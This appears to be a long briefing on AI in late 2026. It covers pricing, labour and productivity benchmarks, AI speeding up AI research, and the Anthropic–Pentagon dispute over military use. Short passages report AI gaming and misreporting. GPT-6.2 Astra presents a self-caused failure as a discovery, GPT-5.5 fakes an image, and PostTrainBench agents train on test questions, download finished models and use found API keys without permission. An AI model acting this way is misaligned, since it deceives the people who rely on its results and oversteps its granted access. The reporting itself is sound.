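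Microsoft is combining per-seat and usage-based pricing. A Copilot seat covers everyday use, and since July customers have paid by use for Cowork, which carries out multi-step tasks within Copilot. On 1 December Microsoft turned on usage billing by default for smaller businesses, with an adjustable limit of 4,000 credits per user per month, according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). Nadella expects IT departments to pay for the seats and other departments to pay for the agents that do their work. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, expects office customers to accept this more slowly than programmers did.

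A seller makes more money from seat pricing when people use the product less, and from usage pricing when they use it more, even if the extra tokens achieve nothing. The price of a finished job is therefore a better guide for customers than the price per token. Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2, but at its highest setting it cost $12.82 per FrontierCode task, for almost the same score that Fable achieved for $6.72. Fable's highest setting cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than the setting below it.

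### The Remote Labor Index

It is harder to judge whether a finished job is good enough than to measure its price. *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is one of the best attempts. It collects 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them for freelance clients. Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, two of the three people who proposed the MAIM theory of deterrence, worked on it.

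Each project includes a client's brief, the files needed and the professional's finished work. One brief is for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another is for a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some large projects raise the averages to 29 hours and $633.

An agent gets the brief and the files. Trained judges then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The agent's score is the percentage of projects on which its work is at least as good as the professional's. The judges agreed with each other more than 94% of the time.

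In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026 Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%, according to results published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Better models caused only part of this rise. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. It also added a second agent, which criticised the work until it approved it or the budget ran out. This arguably makes the scores more realistic, since a company that wanted good work would do the same.

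The scores also suggest when an agent becomes cheaper than a freelancer. The July tests allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. At a success rate of 15.8%, a company that tried the agent on every project would spend up to $949 per acceptable result, well above the average freelance price of $633. At 41.3%, with the same limit, it would spend up to $363. The company would still need someone to pick out the good results, and the agents may succeed mostly on the cheaper projects.

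The index leaves out some kinds of programming and projects that require conversations with the client. An employee's job includes plenty of both. Epoch AI instead tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models met 65% of the requirements, but that a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

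In one failure that would have been easy to miss, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit in an experiment so low that 22% of the runs could not produce an answer, then reported this as an important discovery about the models it was testing.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that the newest models still did not meet Epoch's standard for employees. Epoch had already removed a chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. Models will keep failing a test that drops the tasks they can do, so this result is not necessarily worse than 41.3%.

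When one model checks another's work, it can approve projects that people would reject. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and a judge could catch the fake only by opening the 3D model. Models also tend to make the same mistakes. The data company Toloka tested agents on tasks that involve following company policies. Its *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn’t move* reports that when models from two different developers failed the same task, they shared at least one identical error 71% of the time.

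### Whether people get more work done

Most employees use these products for part of a job and check the results, so the effect on employees' output matters more to buyers than full automation. Controlled studies have found smaller gains than benchmarks might suggest.

The largest experiment with an office assistant gave Copilot to a randomly chosen subset of 7,137 employees at 66 companies. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, several of them at Microsoft, reported the results in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025). In the second half of the six-month trial, employees who used Copilot spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside normal hours. The researchers found no change in the amount or kind of work they did.

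*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) examined whether chatbots affected pay and hours by linking official records to surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful. Users reported saving about 3% of their time, but the study found no significant effect on earnings or hours and ruled out an average effect above 1%.

METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, had 16 experienced software developers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

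All three studies used old models, so they are poor guides to how much time a 2026 model saves. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot with newer ones. Participants had eight hours to make an AI training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot had no group without AI, and models do best on tasks with a clear score, like this one. But the pilot suggests that a new model can make a large difference even to people who already use a good one.

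The older studies are a better guide to what happens to saved time. An employee who finishes the email early may go home, take more care over something else or wait for a colleague. The company produces more only if it reorganises the work, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

The products can still be worth buying. If an employee costs $45 an hour, a $30 licence pays for itself by saving 40 useful minutes a month, which is far too little to show up in national statistics. NHS England is giving Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and staff after a trial that Microsoft says saved 43 minutes per person per day. If the staff estimated the saving themselves, as people often do in such trials, METR's study of developers is a good reason to distrust the number. But even a tenth of that saving would be about 90 minutes per person per month.

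### How competition sets dates and prices

Google announced its Gemini 4 Carbon model on 28 October 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. A rival's launch gives a developer with a nearly finished model a strong reason to stop testing it and start selling it earlier. Anthropic cannot have built Fable 5.2 in response to Carbon, however, because training a frontier model takes longer than the 12 days between the two. A developer can also announce a model before most people can buy it. When Fable 5.2 came out, Google was still offering Carbon only to a limited group, which had begun with selected cybersecurity defenders.

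Prices can change more quickly. Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic then charged 20% less for both input and output on a better model.

Customers can take advantage of such cuts because switching is easy. *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of Microsoft's customers who use models from several providers grew fivefold in the first seven months of 2026. Microsoft can switch too. It aims to match leading models within three to six months at a fraction of the training cost, and says that one of its small models already does the most common Excel tasks about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Whoever controls the harness can move work between models without the customer noticing, which puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a weak position whenever a cheaper model is good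 enough.

Open-weight models add to the pressure because any hosting company can download one and sell access to it, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running it. In Toloka's test, Fable 5 was the most reliable model and cost $4.24 per task, while DeepSeek V4, a Chinese open-weight model, cost 40 cents. If each failure takes $30 of an employee's time to fix, Fable 5 is worth the extra money only if it fails at least 13 percentage points less often than DeepSeek V4. Companies seem to be making this calculation, since Microsoft's revenue from open-source models on Foundry, its service for building AI applications, grew tenfold in a year.

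Cheap models can also lead developers to release new models sooner. A developer can charge a high price for a new closed model only until an open one does the same work. If that takes six months, holding back a finished model for six weeks loses the developer almost a quarter of the time it could have charged that price. The loss is smaller if the open model's makers rely on distillation (training a model on another's outputs), because they cannot start until the closed model is available.

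Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks the model first on its index of ability and puts its price per token at four times the median of comparable models. Anthropic itself recommends Opus 5.5 for most coding and office work, so Fable must do well enough on the hardest jobs to justify its higher price.

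## Using AI to build the next AI

OpenAI and Anthropic sell Codex and Claude Code to customers and use the same agents to write their own research code and run their experiments. A better coding agent can therefore bring in revenue and help the company build its next model sooner, which makes coding agents the closest link between selling AI products and reaching AGI.

*Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customers' prices, more than a programmer with three coding tasks a day would use in a month. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users consumed up to $23,000 a day.

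Heavy use of AI doesn't prove that research is going faster. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but warned that overall progress probably wouldn't speed up by as much.

### The four steps of an experiment

Suppose a researcher thinks a model would learn mathematics faster if it were trained on easy problems first. To test this, the team has to write the code, train some models and evaluate them.

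Agents can suggest many ideas, but people still choose among them. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At OpenAI, people set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

Agents have taken over much more of the coding. They can sort the problems by difficulty, change the training program and fix the errors, but they are weaker on the most complex software. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

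The team then trains one small model with the change and one without, and repeats the comparison at larger sizes if the change helps. Agents can start these runs and watch for problems. They passed 79% of OpenAI's tests of this kind of checking. But the chips still take just as long to finish each run, and other teams want to use them too.

A program can score the finished models on mathematics problems within minutes. Somebody then has to judge whether the improvement is real and would also appear in a model thousands of times larger. That judgement is harder to automate, because nobody can check it until the company has paid to train the larger model.

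OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern" that can, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in November it found that agents completed without help only 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of this progress is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the task takes a human. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

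*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best model's horizon was just under an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year.

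A 27-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long a model works alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people who are new to the project, and an employee who knows the code might need much less time. Most of the tasks have clear instructions and a result that a program can check, and models do worse on messier work.

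Trying again does not always work when a model fails. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the older set of tasks had few long ones. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would change the doubling time by less than 10%.

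Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that going from a time horizon of three minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Both are tenfold increases, so a model's time horizon is not proportional to its ability.

### PostTrainBench

A more direct test is to have an agent train a model. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents small models that had only been pretrained and asked them to raise each model's score on a particular test. An agent had ten hours, one Nvidia H100 chip and access to the web, but no training data or starter code. The full benchmark combines four models with seven tests, including mathematics, programming and creative writing.

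In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a small Google model at programming. Its first training run, on 203,178 examples, ran out of time after nearly six hours with 38% of the work done. It then cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished a run and fixed an error in the model's files. With 48 minutes left, it started a final run on 30,000 examples. The model's score rose from zero to 37.3%, for $4.62 in API fees. An experienced researcher would probably have worked out beforehand that the first run would take too long.

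In March 2026 the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions trained by the models' own makers. The untrained models scored 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples, only 5.1 points below the best agent.

Newer agents do much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results from November for one of the four models, Qwen3-4B.

| Who did the post-training | Average score |
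|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5% |
| The model's maker | 44.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed about four-fifths of the gap between the untrained model and the maker's version, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. It scored higher than the maker's version at calling software tools correctly (93.5% to 84%) but much lower on creative writing (13.6% to 49.2%). The agents had an advantage because they could train for one test at a time, while the maker's version had to be good at everything, but the makers used far more computing power.

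Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training their own, or using, without permission, API keys they had found. In a real laboratory, a faked result could misdirect the next month of experiments.

### Why tenfold coding is not tenfold research

Suppose one experiment takes 20 working days: two for the idea, eight for the code, eight for training and two for evaluation. If agents write the code ten times as fast, coding takes 0.8 days and the whole experiment takes 12.8 days, so research is only 1.56 times as fast.

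| What gets faster | Length of experiment | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, twofold | 16 days | 1.25 |
| Coding, tenfold | 12.8 days | 1.56 |
| Coding becomes instant | 12 days | 1.67 |
| Everything except training, tenfold | 9.2 days | 2.17 |
| Everything except training becomes instant | 8 days | 2.5 |

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a step takes up a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) times as fast. However fast coding becomes, the time spent on the slow steps limits how much the whole process can speed up.

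Researchers can raise the limit by using the chips more efficiently. Agents might catch a bug before it ruins a training run, or design a smaller experiment to answer the same question. Running several experiments at once also helps, but only while there are spare chips.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra works backwards from the overall speed-up to the amount of research work it requires. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If each contributes half of normal progress, doubling the total pace requires algorithms to improve three times as fast, assuming computing power keeps growing at its normal rate. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and chips for experiments. If these matter equally, output from a given supply of chips grows with the square root of the work, so tripling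 output takes nine times as much work.

Cotra allows for a smaller speed-up from AI and gets a range of four to nine. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the current figure might be about ten.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

Cotra's calculation starts from METR's measurement of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Between August and October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

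The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI multiplies their work about twelvefold, close to Cotra's figure of ten. But the developers in METR's earlier experiment thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

If OpenAI's agents help its researchers as much, the speed-up won't widen Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

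### Models that outsiders cannot use

A company can get this help from a model before anyone else can buy it. OpenAI's head of Codex, Thibault Sottiaux, said that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release, and that it had let the team bring some plans forward by six months. Keeping a model private also stops rivals from distilling it, since they never see its outputs. But the company gives up whatever customers would have paid to use the model during that time.

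A company may also hold back a model for safety reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos. A public release would have helped attackers find software flaws before anyone could fix them. METR still had some access to the model and published an early measurement of it in May.

When a company keeps its best model to itself, whatever the motive, outsiders no longer know how capable the most advanced models are. On METR's trend, a model withheld for six months could have about three times the time horizon of the best public one. Customers, rivals and governments would be judging the company by an older product.

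Even invited inspectors cannot publish everything they find. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The commercial reason is sensible, but readers must take METR's word for its conclusions.

Anthropic had already told the public and METR different things. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic privately told METR it was plausible that the factor did exceed two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated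 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the risk of catastrophe from the July models low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

CNAS recommends requiring companies to tell the government about severe risks from internal models. Sarma and colleagues want laboratories to track the automation of their research in a standard way, but note that no company wants to be the first to share these figures.

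### Forecasts for 2027 and later

METR's findings led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point when a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a level well above most definitions of AGI.

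They used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent trend in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

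Most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, so they are less independent than they look. METR's report was also the biggest single influence on the new forecasts. In the forecasters' most aggressive model three months earlier, a speed-up as large as the 1.7-fold they now infer had less than a 4% chance. Such a surprise is a good reason to change the model, but also to wonder whether the measurement is too high.

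Other targets and forecasts are later. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Sarma and colleagues found in early 2026 that prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s.

### The case for slower progress

The strongest case against the 2027 dates comes from the companies' own internal data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from OpenAI and Google with the time horizons that forecasters infer from models' general benchmark scores. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on real work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

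Much of the difference probably comes from how easy the answers are to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Choosing a research direction does not give such quick feedback. If good judgement stays scarce, a laboratory with unlimited coding agents will mostly produce more experiments and will have to wait for chips to run them.

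Real-world horizons could make up even a 33-fold gap with benchmarks in about a year and a half if they also doubled every 3.6 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's real-world horizons grew much more slowly from June to October. Four months is a short period, but if real-world horizons keep growing at the slower rate, the 2027 forecasts are probably too early, even if the benchmark trend continues.

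## Selling frontier AI to the military

The US armed forces buy many of the same models that offices and programmers use. These sales bring in very little of the money that funds the pursuit of AGI, but they have put commercial models into a war and led to a court fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon over who decides what a model may do.

### From the contract to the analyst

A commercial model reaches military users in roughly five steps:

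1. The Pentagon signs a contract, either with the developer or with another company that builds the model into its own product.
2. Officials approve the system for a certain kind of data. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* explains the levels. Impact Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information, Level 6 covers classified data, and Level 7 covers top secret and other highly sensitive data.
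3. Engineers install a copy of the model on servers that connect to a classified network instead of the public internet.
4. They connect the model to software that holds military data. The best-known example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analyses satellite images, drone and radar data and intelligence reports to find possible targets.
5. An analyst or planner asks a question and checks the answer.

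A planner might ask for every fuel depot near an airfield. Maven supplies the records and images, and the model turns them into a list with reasons for each entry. If one depot closed years ago and nobody updated its record, the list will probably still include it, and the planner may have no reason to doubt that entry.

The third step weakens the developer's control. A developer can watch for misuse on its public service and close an account, but it may see nothing on a classified network unless the contract gives its staff access.

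People often talk about "military AI" as one thing, but it includes at least four very different uses.

| Use | What the model does | Who decides | Likely result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | Summarises rules, fills in forms | The employee | A bad document |
| Intelligence analysis | Compares images, messages and reports | The analyst who writes the assessment | A false belief about an enemy |
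| Target selection | Proposes and ranks places to attack | The commander who approves the strike | An attack on the wrong place |
| Autonomous weapons | Choose and attack targets once switched on | Nobody, at the moment of attack | The same, with less chance to stop it |

Pentagon policy does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires that commanders be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. In practice, the difference between the last two rows of the table depends on how carefully people check the proposed targets, because an officer who approves a long list without time to read it is only formally making the decision.

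### What the contracts are worth

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Anthropic's contract was for two years.

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which gives soldiers and civilian staff access to commercial models for unclassified work. It started with Google's Gemini and later added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. After five months, the Pentagon said that more than 1.3 million people had used it and had written "tens of millions of prompts". That is an average of roughly 15 to 70 prompts each, or at most about three a week, so many users had probably done little more than try it.

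The third set of deals came in May 2026, when eight companies agreed to put their technology on classified networks at Levels 6 and 7 "for lawful operational use". They were SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection, a start-up that develops open-weight models. The Pentagon did not say what the deals were worth. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight already had security approval.

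The known military sums are tiny compared with the companies' other sales. If the Pentagon had spent Anthropic's full $200 million evenly over two years, Anthropic would have received $100 million a year. At its pace in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in that much about every 13 hours. For OpenAI, $100 million is about 0.2% of annualised revenue. It would have been below 1% even in 2025, when OpenAI's revenue was about a third as large.

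Selling office licences to the Pentagon would add little to OpenAI's revenue. At $25 a month each, the low end of OpenAI's standard business price, licences for all 1.3 million people who have tried GenAI.mil would bring OpenAI $390 million a year, less than 1% of its revenue.

Military customers can also help a company in court. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the government sided with Elon Musk in a lawsuit over one of his data centres, and told the court that it had used Grok, xAI's model, for strikes on Iran. A data centre can be worth more than a $200 million contract. The government might have supported Musk anyway, but the military's use of Grok gave it a national security argument for doing so.

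### How Anthropic lost the Pentagon

The Pentagon began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic was the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks, which it reached through Palantir. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept its bans on two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

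In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued a memo ordering the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, points out that the order went beyond contracts. Hegseth also told the department to use models without "usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", a phrase that could cover a model's trained refusals. According to the memo, moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

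The two positions collided at the end of February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes most of these dates from the later court opinion:

- 24 February: Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses".
- 26 February: Anthropic refused.
- 27 February: Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply chain risk, and Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.
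- 28 February: The United States and Israel attacked Iran, and American forces reportedly kept using Claude.
- 3 March: Hegseth signed the formal designation.
- 6 March: The Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Officials normally use the supply chain label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth relied on two different laws, and the courts have disagreed.

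| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | A defence procurement law | A 2018 law on supply chain security |
| First ruling | March: blocked most of the government's measures for the time being | April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | August: the Pentagon acted illegally | September: the Pentagon acted lawfully, by two votes to one |
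| Next step | Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal | In October Anthropic asked for a rehearing |

The first rulings were a partial win for Anthropic. MeriTalk reported in April that the company could still work with other government agencies but not with the Pentagon. Defence contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work. The September ruling left the Pentagon's ban in place, and the Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven.

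Krumins and Ligon (2026) report in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that the Washington case was still open in November 2026. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because that court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The ban doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic's business much. A consumer boycott of OpenAI over its deal helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store, and Anthropic's shares had a record debut less than two months after the September defeat.

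### The arguments on each side

The Pentagon mainly argues that an army that relies on a model in wartime cannot let the supplier decide which lawful operations the model will help with. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

Gregory Katsas, who wrote the September ruling, found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that the model would not do work the Pentagon considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Nobody can yet read a model's weights and confirm that it has no hidden limits. Another judge in the majority, Neomi Rao, called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can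 Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Anthropic replies that the government has punished it for negotiating. In its petition, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without any sign of hostility. It also says that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence that the company had acted maliciously.

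These arguments are partly about different things. The Pentagon is surely free to buy from someone who accepts its terms, and Anthropic could refuse to sell. The label goes further because it also controls what other companies may use in their defence work. Fear of black-box models is a weak reason to single out Anthropic for the label, because OpenAI's and Google's models are black boxes too. The better reason is that Anthropic had openly said it would not let Claude do certain things.

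The Washington Post reported that commanders relied on Claude so heavily during the war that the government would have used its legal powers to keep it if Anthropic had tried to withdraw. This makes it harder to believe that officials thought Claude was dangerous to use, but it also supports their worry about depending on a supplier who might leave. In April, the appeals court cited the "active military conflict" as a reason not to suspend the designation and described the harm to Anthropic as a fairly contained financial risk.

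Anthropic's limits were also narrower than the argument about them might suggest, since they allowed Claude to propose targets as long as a person made the decision. In a June interview with Bloomberg, Amodei said he did not know whether Claude had played any part in the strike on a school in Minab, the deadliest known mistake of the Iran war. He said such a use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines.

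### OpenAI's deal and policy by contract

OpenAI negotiated its agreement in a few days. Sam Altman later admitted it was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Hundreds of employees of OpenAI and Google signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and by 2 March Altman had announced amendments to the agreement on social media.

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon permits "any lawful use" and relies on existing laws and Pentagon policies to address surveillance and autonomous weapons. The amendments bar the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use the system.

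OpenAI's limits sound like Anthropic's, but Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the important difference is who interprets them. Anthropic wanted explicit bans that it could enforce itself, while OpenAI's limits refer to laws that the government interprets. A company that disagrees with the government's interpretation can usually complain only afterwards.

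The word "intentionally" leaves a lot of room for interpretation. An analyst might use a model to search phone-location data for foreign agents and get results that reveal where hundreds of Americans live. The Pentagon could reasonably say that it had kept to the agreement because the analyst was not trying to watch Americans, though the people whose homes were revealed might disagree.

OpenAI relies more on technical protection. Its models run only in the cloud, its own software monitors requests and can block them, and staff with security clearances stay involved. Tillipman thinks this may be the most meaningful safeguard, because it can stop misuse before it happens. But OpenAI's description of the agreement doesn't make clear what happens if the software blocks a lawful request, and Hegseth's memo suggests the Pentagon would want the software changed. Altman told employees that they "do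 not get to make operational decisions", and hoped that good models would persuade the government to put up with OpenAI's safeguards.

Tillipman's wider objection is to "regulation by contract". Private deals now contain many of the rules on military AI, and they bind only the companies that sign them. The public cannot read most of them, and the two sides can change them without a vote. The law gives little help when they disagree:

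- Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that objects to an order usually has to keep working and seek money later.
- The AI deals may well be "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the normal purchasing rules. In that case, even the process for resolving disputes depends on what the two sides negotiated.
- A supplier that cancels the contract ends future use, but can't undo what has already happened.

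Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to settle these questions. The main objection is that Congress is slow. Officials would also be the first to interpret a new law, often in secret, and the September ruling suggests that some judges will defer to them on national security.

Competition is still a strong reason to prefer a law. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI accepted different ones within hours, and Altman predicted that at least one rival, probably xAI, would tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want". If companies negotiate separately, the one that asks for the fewest limits has an advantage. A law would apply to all of them, so none could win a contract by dropping its limits. The agency that buys for civilian departments has proposed a similar rule against AI systems that refuse requests because of their makers' policies, so the pressure may also spread beyond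 the armed forces.

### Maven in the Iran war

American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, with help from Maven. The total reached 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters, says that Maven supported almost all the American strikes. In March the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which is meant to secure its long-term funding.

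The US military used at least two commercial models in selecting or attacking targets. The Washington Post reported that Claude was generating proposed targets inside Maven. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told the court in the data-centre case that a government version of Grok had supported attacks on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Neither account makes clear how many targets a model found first or how often people rejected its suggestions.

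A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people can check targets at the same time. If each target took one person half an hour, checking the first day's list would have taken 500 hours of work, or about 42 people on 12-hour shifts. Planners had probably also prepared many of the targets before the war. The speed therefore doesn't prove that nobody checked the targets, but careful checking would have required a large staff.

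The strikes did not win the war, and nine months later Iran was still attacking American forces and ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". This is only one case, but it weakens the claim that better AI automatically gives an army dominance.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and its grounds, killing more than 150 people. Amnesty International counted 120 children among the dead, and a Bloomberg investigation counted at least 123. Both attribute the strike to the United States, though Trump initially blamed Iran.

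The explanation is less certain, because it comes from officials who described an unpublished Pentagon review to Bloomberg. They blamed old intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a strongly partisan newsletter. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) describes the basic problem as the military not having updated its record of the site after the site changed. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November.

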